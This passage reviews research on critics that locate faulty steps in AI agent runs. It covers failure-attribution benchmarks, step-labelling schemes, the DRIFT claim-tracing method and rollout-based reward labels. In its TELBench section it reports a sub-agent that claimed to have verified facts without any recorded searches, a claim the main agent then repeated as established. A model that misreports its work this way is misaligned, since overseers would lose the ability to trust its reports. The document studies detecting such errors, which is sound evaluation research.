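Zheng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model that names the wrong step still contains information about which step caused the failure. They used seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. As a model reads a log, it produces activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its next word. The team recorded them at the end of every step and used them to train a linear probe. The probe scores each step with a weighted sum of its activations. Training adjusts the weights so that labelled failure steps score higher than other steps. On a new log, the probe chooses the step with the highest score.

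The team then tried to bring this information into the model's answer with a method it calls grafting. Attention heads are small components of a language model that determine which earlier words influence the next one. The team identified "locator" heads, which tend to attend to the failure step, and "writer" heads, which contribute most to the step number the model gives. It used a vote among the locator heads to choose a step, then adjusted the writer heads to favour that step.

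These are the step accuracies averaged over the seven models, in percent:

| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three prompts for each model | 18.1 | 8.2 |
| Grafting | 31.1 | 21.4 |
| Linear probe | 42.6 | 24.0 |

The probe and grafting each beat the best prompt for every model on both kinds of run. On short runs, a probe on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.6%, slightly higher than the much larger Opus 4.8 scored when answering in words. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. Phan and colleagues similarly found that a reasoning model can get past an arithmetic error without mentioning it.

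The comparison favours the probe, however, because it learned from labelled examples and the prompted models did not. In Magentic-One, decisive steps cluster near the beginning of a run, and the browsing agent is responsible for many of them. A probe could learn these patterns without recognizing any mistake. Training a classifier on only each step's position and agent would be a simple test of this, but the paper reports no such baseline.

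The team also trained two probes per layer, which gives 48 for a model with 24 layers, and does not explain how it chose which to report. If it picked whichever did best on the test runs, the scores are too high, particularly with only 28 long runs. The objection about labels applies less to grafting, because the model still produces the answer itself, but the team did use labelled runs to select the locator heads.

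### What the log leaves out

The Who&When logs record what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. In the ferry example, such a log shows the checker approving the plan, but not whether the planner told the checker to open the timetable or whether the checker received the searcher's figure. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When runs, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone.

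TraceElephant records both the inputs and outputs of every agent, along with its exchanges with tools and metadata describing the system and its agents. Its 220 failures come from 380 runs of three systems: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-agent, a single agent that repairs software. For SWE-agent, critics attribute a failure to a functional part, such as planning or tool use, instead of a separate agent. The benchmark also provides the software needed to rerun each system.

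Three annotators with experience of building such systems labelled the failures. Before discussing them, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Chen and colleagues also write that they divided the runs among the annotators in that round, so it is unclear how many runs were labelled by more than one annotator, as this statistic requires.

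The default critic is GPT-4o working as a small agent, which can look up the inputs and outputs of individual steps before it answers. With full traces, its step accuracy was 30.3% and its agent accuracy 65.9%. Removing parts of the trace lowered step accuracy as follows, in percent:

| What the critic can see | Whole log at once | Looking up steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 28 | 30 |
| Trace without metadata | 21 | 23 |
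| Trace without inputs | 18 | 19 |
| Agents' outputs only | 16 | 17 |

Full traces therefore add about 13 points to step accuracy, nearly doubling it. Agent accuracy rises less, from 54% to 66%. Some of this effect probably comes from the definition of the decisive step. Judging whether a checker failed in its duty requires knowing its instructions, which a critic that sees only outputs can't read. With labels that follow the Who&When definition, the inputs might matter less.

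In Chen and colleagues' output-only results, the method that uses the whole log found the step that caused the failure 16% of the time and the responsible agent 51% of the time. They consider this consistent with the Who&When results. That is true of Who&When's short runs, but on its long runs the same method found the step only 3.5% to 5.3% of the time. The benchmarks also count steps differently, since the Who&When logs split Magentic-One's choice of the next speaker into several steps.

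The results also differ on how to present a log. Reading step by step gave GPT-4o its best step accuracy on Who&When, except on short runs without the answer, where repeated halving did better. On TraceElephant, step-by-step reading reached 16.7%, against 28.1% for reading everything at once. Chen and colleagues suggest that TraceElephant's longer traces overload the model when it reads them in growing pieces. The benchmarks' definitions may also explain the difference, because a critic that stops at the first mistake would stop at the searcher in the ferry example, which is right for Who&When and wrong for TraceElephant.

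Errors near the start of a long run are the hardest to find. In Magentic-One's runs, step accuracy was 8% when the decisive step fell in the first third, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A poor plan may cause no visible trouble for dozens of steps, and the trouble then draws attention away from the plan. *AgentTrace* (2026) classified 173 wrong answers from a language model acting as judge and found that in 47.4% of them the model had picked the step where the error became visible instead of the step where it began. Methods that compare a run with successful ones, as *Error Trace Regression* does, might catch some of these early errors.

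### Running the system again

A critic with access to the system can test the steps it proposes by rerunning the task. In Chen and colleagues' version, GPT-4o proposes up to three candidate steps and describes what should have happened at each. The program then reruns the task, and when it reaches a candidate step, it changes the agent's input so that the agent avoids the supposed mistake. GPT-4o checks whether the next three steps go as they should.

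Re-running raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain is two more correct answers for each of the three systems, or six out of 220, which is too few to show that re-running helps.

The test is also weaker than either definition of the decisive step because it doesn't check whether the altered run succeeds. Chen and colleagues stop after three steps because many failures come from the design of the whole system, so even a good correction may not lead to success, and because longer runs drift for unrelated reasons. The first reason is a serious problem for the counterfactual definition. If no single correction would make a run succeed, the run has no decisive step under that definition, yet the annotators still had to label one.

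### Showing the critic the right answer

Developers who test a system on questions with known answers can show those answers to the critic. In the ferry example, a critic that knows the answer is 17:30 can add 70 minutes, get 18:40 and look for the step where the team should have found that time. The correct answer narrows the search for the faulty step but does not identify it.

Zhang and colleagues write that the answer improved every method on every measure. In their table, it improved agent accuracy in all six comparisons, by between 2 and 16 points, but step accuracy in only three of six. Step accuracy was slightly lower with the answer when GPT-4o read short runs all at once (12.5% against 13.5%) and when it read long runs step by step (7.0% against 8.8%). Repeated halving had the same step accuracy on long runs with or without the answer.

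The exceptions amount to only about one run each, while two of the gains are large. On short runs, giving GPT-4o the answer added 10.2 points when it read step by step and 7.4 points when it halved the log. On the long runs, GPT-4o found too few steps in any condition to show whether the answer helps.

TraceElephant gives a more consistent result. The answer raised both step and agent accuracy for all five methods on each of the three systems. For SWE-agent, which has no answer to compare with, the critic saw the results of the software tests instead. These are the average step accuracies, in percent:

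| Method | Answer shown | No answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 28.1 | 22.7 | 5.4 |
| Step by step | 16.7 | 12.5 | 4.2 |
| Repeated halving | 12.9 | 9.1 | 3.8 |
| Looking up steps | 30.3 | 26.1 | 4.2 |
| Looking up steps and re-running | 33.3 | 27.6 | 5.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that re-running the system partly makes up for not having the correct answer. But without the answer, the method that re-runs the system loses more points of step accuracy than any other. As a proportion of its score, it loses less than three of the other methods but more than the one that looks up steps without re-running the system. A critic that monitors agents at work won't have the answer, so the scores measured without the answer are a better guide to how it would perform.

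### When experts choose different steps

Step accuracy may also be low because some failures have no single right step to find. In and colleagues asked three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, to read 289 failed runs and mark every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. In one of their examples, an analyst expects the agents to search the web first and objects to an early step. Another analyst, who would also accept writing code first, considers that step fine.

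The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, and the researchers deliberately gave them no guidance on what a correct strategy would be. The experts might have agreed more often if they had been required to choose one decisive step under a fixed definition, as the TraceElephant annotators were.

In et al. then asked several models to find the steps that made the agent fail. They sampled each model three times and ranked the steps by how often it chose them. They scored each ranking against the experts' from 0 to 1, giving the most credit for placing steps that more experts had marked near the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs from Magentic-One, where a random ranking scored 0.13, and 0.79 on runs from CaptainAgent, where a random ranking scored 0.31. The researchers conclude that earlier near-random results came from assuming a single right step, rather than from the models'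 lack of ability.

The evidence supports only part of this conclusion. The models were newer than GPT-4o, and the October 2026 retest shows that newer models also do much better when only one step counts as right. The paper does not report how well one expert's ranking would match the others', so the score of 0.44 on the longer runs is hard to judge.

Reasoning models had no clear advantage on this measure either. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs, about the same as the ordinary GPT-4.1 at 0.43, and 0.39 on the CaptainAgent runs, where GPT-4.1 scored 0.68 and even Qwen3-8B scored 0.67. Mixing different models helped more. Using GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 once each scored 0.50 on the Magentic-One runs, compared with 0.44 for using Sonnet three times.

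## Judging every step of an agent that explores

Failure attribution identifies the one step that made a run fail. Developers who want to train an agent, or to pick the best of several runs, need to judge every step, including those in successful runs. Labeling each step right or wrong is not enough, because an agent researching a question has to try things before it knows whether they will work, and a search that finds nothing may still have been sensible.

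Suppose someone asks a research agent who designed the Corvane Bridge and how many years it was open before the flood of 1958 destroyed it.

| Step | What the agent does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Searches for the bridge's name and finds only pages about a railway station | 0 |
| 1 | Guesses that the designer was Tomas Reul, who built other bridges nearby, and opens a page about him, which does not mention this one | 0 |
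| 2 | Opens a county archive page, which says that work began in 1931 and traffic first crossed in 1934 | +1 |
| 3 | Notes that the bridge opened in 1931 | −1 |
| 4 | Subtracts 1931 from 1958 and gets 27 | −1 |
| 5 | Finds on the archive page that Ines Varga designed the bridge | +1 |
| 6 | Answers "27 years, Ines Varga" | −1 |

The right answer is 24 years. Steps 0 and 1 brought the agent no closer to it, but neither was a mistake. Punishing such steps in training might teach the agent to settle for its first idea, while rewarding them might teach it to keep searching. A critic that counts every unhelpful step as wrong would also fail the first-error task here, because it would return step 0 instead of step 3.

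### Three labels and a rule about dependence

The labels in the table follow the scheme of Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), who published *AgentProcessBench* in March 2026:

- +1 for a step that is correct and clearly advances the task, which includes noticing and fixing an earlier mistake
- 0 for a reasonable step that makes little difference, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be dead or restating a plan
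- −1 for a step that is wrong or harmful, such as misreading a tool's output, inventing evidence, breaking a rule of the task or repeating a failed action without changing anything

The same failed search can therefore earn a 0 the first time and a −1 when the agent repeats it unchanged.

After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to a part of the task that the mistake does not affect. Step 4 therefore gets −1 although its subtraction is right, and step 5 gets +1. Fan and colleagues adopted this convention to reduce disagreement between annotators. Pandit and colleagues used a similar one for competition mathematics.

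The dataset uses 50 tasks from each of four benchmarks: HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages; GAIA, which sets practical research tasks; BFCL, which tests calls to software functions; and τ²-Bench, which simulates customer-service conversations governed by company rules. Five models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, attempted every task, producing 1,000 runs with 8,509 steps to label.

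Two annotators, each with at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models, labelled every run independently. They agreed on 89.1% of steps before discussing differences. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as Krippendorff's alpha does, was 0.767. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 53% of steps by chance, since most steps get +1.

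The annotators also saw official solutions and labels proposed by three language models, which could have pushed them towards the same answers. But their final labels matched each model's on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, so they did not simply copy the models.

### The same models with and without thinking

Fan and colleagues tested 20 critics with two measures. Step accuracy is the share of all steps that the critic labels correctly. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the critic and the annotators give their first −1 to the same step. A run in which the annotators gave no −1 counts as correct if the critic gives none either.

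Eight pairs of critics differ mainly in whether they reason at length:

| Critic | Step accuracy, off → on | Gain | First-error accuracy, off → on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 78.3 → 81.6 | 3.3 | 55.0 → 65.8 | 10.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.4 → 75.9 | 4.5 | 56.8 → 62.4 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4 → 72.8 | 1.4 | 55.2 → 59.6 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.1 → 71.0 | 0.9 | 58.3 → 57.5 | −0.8 |
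| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | 65.0 → 68.5 | 3.5 | 43.9 → 52.0 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 → 63.2 | 6.1 | 40.7 → 46.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 58.9 → 60.0 | 1.1 | 44.4 → 44.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9 → 58.8 | 2.9 | 38.9 → 44.1 | 5.2 |

For Gemini, "off" means the minimal thinking setting. The two models marked 2507 come in separate Instruct and Thinking versions, so those pairs may differ in other ways too.

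Thinking raised step accuracy in all eight pairs, by 3.0 points on average. It raised first-error accuracy in six pairs, and the average gain over all eight was 4.8 points. On mathematics, Sun and colleagues measured far larger gains for two of these models, 19.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 16.4 for Qwen3-8B. The comparison is rough because their score is F1, not accuracy, but it suggests that these two small models gain about a third as much here as on mathematics. DeepSeek-V3.2, which gained almost nothing on mathematics, gained somewhat more here.

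The benefit also varies by benchmark. Averaged over the eight pairs, thinking added 6.6 points of first-error accuracy on GAIA, 6.5 on τ²-Bench, 3.9 on BFCL and 2.3 on HotpotQA. Individual models can differ a lot from these averages. On BFCL, Gemini gained 23.2 points and GPT-5.2 lost 8.4. GPT-5.2-Chat, a version tuned for conversation, averaged 61.1% first-error accuracy, higher than either version of GPT-5.2 in the table. Fan and colleagues suspect that current thinking models suit single hard questions better than long exchanges with tools and users, but did not test this.

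### Critics that approve too much

Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and the Thinking version of Qwen3-30B. Both gave +1 too often, Qwen more so than Gemini. PRMs trained on mathematics erred in the same direction on science problems.

Step accuracy hides this bias. The published shares of each label imply that a critic that always answered +1 would score about 63% on the whole benchmark. Eight of the 20 critics scored lower. On BFCL, where most steps are correct, the same strategy would score about 77%, and only Gemini and Kimi with thinking on clearly beat it. First-error accuracy is the better measure, because a critic that always answers +1 gets no credit on a run that contains an error.

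The paper's abstract calls telling neutral steps from wrong ones a significant challenge, but its analysis shows that critics more often mistake a neutral step for a good one. In the bridge example, such a critic would count the search that found only a railway station as progress. Fan and colleagues point out that the value of an exploratory step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses a page it opened earlier.

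Neutral steps make up only about 5% of the total, though, and at most about 10% of any part of the benchmark. A critic that mislabelled all of them would lose only about five points of overall step accuracy. Critics lose more by accepting wrong steps.

Step labels can also make a weak agent look better than it is. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five agents, yet a relatively high share of its steps were correct. This is because it tended to give up early on hard tasks, which left less time for its mistakes to lead to others.

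Even imperfect step labels can help to choose among several attempts. Fan and colleagues took eight runs per task on GAIA and had critics pick one. DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking chose correctly on 56.6% of tasks when it judged only whether each run had succeeded, and on 64.2% when it also used its step labels. The percentages fit a test of 53 tasks, so the gain is probably four tasks. All five critics did better with step labels, by one to eight tasks.

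### Errors in runs that succeed

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, studied agents that answer hard questions by searching the web over many steps. They gave 465 tasks from three benchmarks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each in two agent frameworks, for a total of 2,790 runs.

Different frameworks log very different things as a "step", so the team divided every run into spans. A span is a stretch of work with one local aim, such as finding candidates or checking a date. A new span starts when the agent changes what it is looking for, which candidates it considers or what it is trying to verify. Repeated searches with the same aim stay in one span.

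Two language models from different companies then proposed spans that might contain errors, and two experts from a pool of seven checked each proposal against the log. The experts could reject proposals and add errors they found themselves. Each of the seven spent more than 300 hours on the work.

Each span is labeled error or non-error, with no neutral category. A span is an error if it introduces, relies on, amplifies or finalizes a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affects the path to the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent recovers from do not count as errors.

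By this definition, 97.3% of the failed runs and 36.9% of the successful ones (roughly 500 runs) contain an error. In one of these successful runs, the agent had to identify an essay from clues about its author, including seven talks she gave about the Siege of Leningrad. A sub-agent reported that it had verified all seven talks, although the log contains no searches by that sub-agent. The main agent repeated the claim as established fact and gave the correct title. A developer who checked only final answers would have counted this run as sound, and training on such labels would reward the agent for unsupported claims like this one.

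Under this definition, only 2.9% of the spans in which an agent searches for information are errors, compared with 60.5% of those in which it decides between candidates and 51.8% of those in which it writes the final answer. The rate for searching is low partly because a failed search does not count as an error.

The team built a benchmark called TELBench from 1,000 of the 1,890 runs with at least one error, choosing runs with clear evidence and stable boundaries. The runs average 12 spans, and the team classed 600 as easy and 400 as hard. As in the failure-attribution benchmarks, every run contains at least one error.

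### Tracing claims through a run

Wang and colleagues also propose DRIFT, a method that judges what the agent came to believe before it judges any span. It needs no training and consists of prompts to an ordinary language model. Applied to the bridge example, treating each step as a span, it works like this:

1. The first stage lists the claims that matter to the answer. For each claim, it notes where the claim first appears, where the agent starts to rely on it and which later spans use it. "The bridge opened in 1931" appears at step 3, and steps 4 and 6 use it. "Reul designed the bridge" stays a guess that nothing depends on.
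2. The next stage looks in the log for evidence and classes the support for each claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. The archive page directly supports Varga as the designer but conflicts with 1931 as the opening year.
3. The last stage follows the badly supported claims forward and marks the spans that commit to them or build on them, which are 3, 4 and 6. It leaves the guess about Reul alone.

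The paper also includes prompts for specialist auditors that work between the second and third stages. Each checks one kind of claim, such as a computation or a person's identity, mainly to remove false alarms.

The table compares DRIFT with the same model reading the whole run once. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged spans that are errors) and recall (the share of errors that the critic flags).

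| Critic | F1 over spans, whole run → DRIFT | First-error accuracy, whole run → DRIFT | First-error accuracy on hard runs, whole run → DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9 → 52.5 | 14.9 → 20.8 | 5.0 → 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 → 50.5 | 10.3 → 23.7 | 1.8 → 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 → 54.9 | 11.3 → 24.1 | 4.8 → 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 → 48.4 | 15.7 → 19.9 | 8.5 → 9.0 |

Critics that read the whole run once did little better at finding the first error than picking one of 12 spans at random, which would succeed about 8% of the time. DRIFT improved span-level F1 by up to 30 points but first-error accuracy by at most 13.4, although the abstract reports gains of up to 30 points in both. DRIFT also used about three times as many tokens per run with GPT-5.4 and almost five times as many with Gemini.

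The paper gives the Claude model it tested as Sonnet 4.5 in its description of the experiment but as Sonnet 4.6 in its tables of results and token use. Wang and colleagues' project page also lists 4.6, so that version is more likely. Sonnet 4.5 produced some of the runs, which may be why it appears in the description.

One run shows why the first error is much harder to find than errors in general. The agent had to identify a snooker match from a long list of conditions. It settled on a 2021 final before checking most of them, and later used the winner's career to satisfy a condition about the loser. Most of the simpler critics flagged only the later contradiction. DRIFT with Claude or DeepSeek also found the early commitment that led to it.

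General-purpose coding agents did not help as much. OpenAI's Codex, adapted to this task, lowered DeepSeek's first-error accuracy from 10.3% to 6.4% and raised Claude's only from 11.3% to 11.9%. None of these experiments compares results with thinking mode on and off, so they do not show how much long reasoning contributes.

### TRAIL and its later scores

*TRAIL*, an older benchmark by Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) at Patronus AI, requires more detailed answers from a critic. It draws on 148 runs on GAIA and SWE-bench, in which annotators found 841 errors. The critic has to give the location of each error and its type, chosen from a list of about 20 (such as "goal deviation" and "formatting error"). Joint accuracy gives credit only if both are right.

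The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a joint accuracy of 18.3% on the GAIA runs and 5.0% on the SWE-bench runs, which the paper summarizes as 11%. All the reasoning models except o1 did better than the non-reasoning ones. Deshpande and colleagues also ran OpenAI's o3 at high, medium and low reasoning effort, and all its scores fell as effort decreased. Its F1 for naming error types, for example, fell from 29.6 to 27.7 to 26.4. This is one of the few tests on agent logs that vary only the amount of reasoning, and the effect is small.

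Two teams have since tested much newer models, in percent:

| Source | Critic | Method | Share taken of | GAIA runs | SWE-bench runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madvil and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Whole run at once | errors the critic reports | 14.6 | 1.4 |
| Madvil and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Span by span | errors the critic reports | 61.6 | 63.8 |
| Sanayei and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | Whole run at once | errors the annotators marked | 22 | 4 |
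| Sanayei and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claims checked against the log | errors the annotators marked | 44 | 10 |

The first two rows come from *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* by Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026). They work at Deepchecks, which sells evaluation tools, and they developed the span-by-span method themselves. The other two rows come from *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* by Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (October 2026). Their method resembles DRIFT in that a separate check compares each claim about the run with the log before the critic may rely on it.

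The two pairs of rows use different definitions of joint accuracy. A critic can score well under the first by reporting only the errors it is sure of, and under the second by reporting many, so comparing the 61.6% with the 44% does not show which method is better. Within each pair, a critic that reads the whole run at once still scores about as low as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in 2025.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports an even worse result for an older model, GPT-4o, which saw only the name, status and attributes of each step in 143 TRAIL runs. It never chose exactly the right step and came within two steps in 18% of runs. Always choosing the middle step would have been exactly right in 10% of the GAIA runs.

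### Length, missing evidence or a vague idea of error

Deshpande and colleagues found that scores on TRAIL fall as runs get longer. TRAIL's GAIA runs average about 287,000 tokens and its SWE-bench runs about 617,000. In May 2026, Madvil and colleagues still had to exclude 23% to 29% of the SWE-bench runs for models that read the whole log at once, because the logs did not fit in their context windows. Qi and colleagues found the critical step in 52.8% of failed τ²-Bench runs but in only 24.4% of failed runs on software tasks that average 120 steps.

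However, length cannot explain the low scores on TELBench. GPT-5.4 read only about 5,900 tokens per run there, including instructions, and still found the first error in 14.9% of runs. In AgentProcessBench, 17 of the 20 critics had higher first-error accuracy on τ²-Bench than on GAIA, although the τ²-Bench runs have more than twice as many steps. This is possibly in part because more of the τ²-Bench runs succeeded, and successful runs are less likely to contain an error for the critic to locate.

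Missing evidence is a more plausible cause on TELBench. A record of about 5,900 tokens can hardly contain all the web pages that an agent reads during a research run, so critics probably see a shortened version. In the run about the Leningrad talks, the error label is there because the sub-agent's searches are missing from the log. The label would be the same if the agent had done the searches but the framework had not recorded them.

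Sanayei and colleagues measured how the available evidence affects a critic's judgments, using 860 written criteria for judging agents' work. Their critic normally has access to the agent's log and the files and data the agent left behind. Without the log, its F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.81. Giving it the entire log at once, instead of letting it look up the relevant parts, changed F1 by only 0.01.

The same study also shows how much depends on a clear definition of error. For 100 runs by a personal-assistant agent, annotators judged 2,586 criteria written in advance, such as whether the agent consulted a particular bank account before reporting a total. GPT-5.6 Sol, using the team's method, disagreed with the annotators on only 65. All but three of these disagreements were about how to read the criterion, not about what had happened. Usually the model read the wording more strictly than the annotators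 did.

On TRAIL, where the critic has to apply broad error types, the same model and method located 73% of the marked spans in the GAIA runs, but joint accuracy was only 44%. Inconsistent labels may explain some of the gap. Madvil and colleagues at Deepchecks show one run in which an agent makes the same malformed request four times, and the annotators blamed the tool call for the first two and the model's message for the other two. Another span carries both "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance" for a single failure. Deepchecks is a vendor with a competing method, so it has some interest in finding fault with the benchmark, but the examples are specific enough for others to check.

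AgentProcessBench has the clearest rules of the three benchmarks, and two annotators agree on about nine steps in ten. The best critic matches the final labels on 81.6% of steps and finds the first error in 65.8% of runs, so vague definitions alone cannot explain its mistakes. But Fan and colleagues gave the annotators the official solutions, after pilot annotators had struggled to agree on runs with complex tool use, such as those from GAIA and τ²-Bench. A critic gets only the task and the log, and experts with only those might also miss many first errors.

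## How final answers become step labels, and what is lost without them

Two people could label every step in Fan and colleagues' agent benchmark, but training a PRM can take a million labelled steps, and few teams can pay people to label that many. Most developers instead have a program work out the labels from known final answers, a method that suits mathematics far better than law or open-ended research.

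### Continuing from a step

The usual method, rollout labelling, comes from *Math-Shepherd* (2023). Many papers call it Monte Carlo estimation. To label step t of a solution, a program removes everything after that step and has a language model, the completer, finish the solution N times. It then compares the completer's answers, a₁ to a_N, with the known answer a*. The label can be hard or soft:

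hard label = 1 if a_j = a* for at least one j, and 0 otherwise

soft label = (number of answers equal to a*) / N

*Math-Shepherd* set N to 8. In the notebook problem from the first section, the right change is €35.20, and the first mistake is a wrong subtraction in step 2. Eight continuations from each step might turn out like this:

| Cut after | Continuations that reach €35.20 | Soft label | Hard label |
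|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (sound) | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 2 (wrong) | 1, in which the completer rechecks the subtraction | 0.125 | 1 |
| Step 3 (builds on the mistake) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hard labels put the first error at step 3, one step late, because the completer repaired the mistake once. If a weak completer fails all eight times from a sound step in a difficult problem, the label puts the error too early. Both happen because the label measures whether the completer can still reach the answer, which depends on the completer as well as the step.

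The method also takes a lot of computation. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCAN* that a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations. In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) look for the first error by repeatedly halving the solution, and start nearer the beginning on hard problems, where errors tend to come sooner. This took 64% less computation than checking the steps in order.

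### When a guess hits the right answer

Suppose a completer that starts from a wrong step still gives the right answer with probability q each time. If the continuations are independent, all N miss with probability (1 − q)^N, so the hard label accepts the wrong step with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N

The table gives this probability for N = 8, and for a stricter rule that accepts a step only if at least three continuations are right.

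| Type of answer | q | Wrong step passes, one right answer needed | Wrong step passes, three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number that is hard to guess | 0.01 | 0.08 | below 0.001 |
| Ten options | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Four options | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Yes or no | 0.50 | 0.996 | 0.86 |

On a ten-option question, such as those in MMLU-Pro, guessing alone causes more than half of the wrong steps to be accepted. It also makes the label for the first error fall too late in some solutions. If each later step is accepted with the same probability q, the label falls on the true first error in 43% of cases, one step late in 25%, and more than one step late in 32%.

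The stricter rule also rejects more sound steps. If the completer can finish a hard problem 30% of the time from a sound step, the usual rule has a 6% chance of rejecting that step and the stricter one 55%. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried cut-offs from one to seven right continuations out of eight, and their critics got worse as the cut-off rose. They trained only on mathematical problems, so a higher cut-off might still be better for multiple-choice questions.

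Pure guessing is only a reference point. A mistake may lead the completer to the same wrong option every time, which lowers q, or the completer may correct the mistake, which raises q well above chance.

Sun, Du and colleagues instead divide the completer's success rate from the step by its success rate from the bare question, and accept the step if the ratio is above 0.5. They weight the continuations by the probability the completer assigned to them, rather than counting them equally. They chose 0.5 after examining 1,000 human-labeled steps, in which some wrong steps had still led to at least one right answer.

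This helps against guessing, but only on questions the completer can usually solve. If it solves a ten-option question 60% of the time from scratch and guesses right 10% of the time after a mistake, the ratio is 0.17 and the test rejects the wrong step. If it solves the question only 15% of the time, the ratio is 0.67 and the wrong step passes. Guessing lets a wrong step pass when the success rate from scratch is below twice the chance of guessing right, which means below 20% with ten options and below 50% with four.

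### The labels are noisy in mathematics too

*Math-Shepherd* compared its hard labels with human labels on 160 steps from grade-school problems. The hard labels matched the human labels 86% of the time with four continuations and less often with more, because extra continuations gave wrong steps more chances to be labeled correct.

Later checks on harder problems found much more noise. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used seven models to produce hard labels for steps from competition-style problems, then compared them with human labels. The two matched in only 61% to 66.5% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

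Ding and colleagues ran four completers on the human-labelled solutions in ProcessBench to test whether their labels place errors too early or too late. On problems a completer seldom solved, its labels tended to put the error too early. On problems it usually solved, the labelled error was mostly close to the true one but fell after it more often than before it, as we would expect from the guessing calculation.

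Zhang, Zheng and colleagues measured how the source of the labels affects the finished critic. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions in two ways, by rollouts and by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge each step, and trained a 7-billion-parameter critic on each version. They trained a third critic on about 264,000 samples that people had labelled. These are the F1 scores on ProcessBench:

| Source of step labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
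|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Rollouts were the best source of labels for grade-school problems, which completers nearly always solve, and by far the worst for Olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench, the critic trained on rollout labels accepted only 41.3% of the sound solutions, against 97.1% for the judge-trained critic. This fits the idea that failed continuations taught it to reject sound steps.

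The ranking of the three critics changes when they only have to pick the best of eight solutions. The rollout-trained critic did best, at 65.9% against 65.3% and 64.9% for the other two, but choosing the most common answer did slightly better, at 66.2%. A rollout label predicts whether the final answer will be right, so it is better suited to choosing answers than to finding errors.

The difference is clearest in the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. A critic trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data found the wrong step in 3.8% of these cases, averaged over the four problem sets, while one trained on human labels found it in 38.2%.

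### What else a known answer is good for

Even developers who don't use rollouts get a lot of help from a known answer.

Comparing a model judge's labels with rollouts can filter out bad labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only the solutions for which both methods indicated the same first wrong step. This left about 40% of the data, but a critic trained on it did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. With the same filter and more data, the team's released 7-billion-parameter critic scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the critic trained on human labels alone.

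The final answer can also guide whoever labels the steps, whether human annotators, as in ProcessBench and AgentProcessBench, or a model looking for the decisive step in a failed agent run.

The final answer can also be used to reward a critic directly, by giving the critic credit whenever its verdict on a whole trace agrees with the answer. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes a related method that trains a critic to score steps using only the correctness of final answers. The method assumes that a trace with a right answer has no wrong steps and a trace with a wrong answer has at least one. This assumption often fails on hard problems, such as those from Omni-MATH.

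The table shows how these uses fare where the final answer is missing or unreliable.

| Material | Rollout labelling | Filtering and guiding labels | Rewarding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and history | Fails on disputed questions, and yes-or-no rulings are easy to guess | A model essay helps, but a sound argument may depart from it | Possible for questions with a settled answer, though guesses earn credit |
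| Open-ended science | Impossible until someone finds the answer | Possible for questions that researchers have since settled | Possible only long after the critic gives its verdict |
| Code with incomplete tests | Possible, but bugs that the tests miss always pass | A failed test is good evidence and a passed one is weak | Penalizes a critic for reporting a bug that the tests miss |
| Agent tasks that nobody can replay | Impossible, because the program can't return to step t | Possible if someone recorded the outcome | Possible for verdicts on the whole run |

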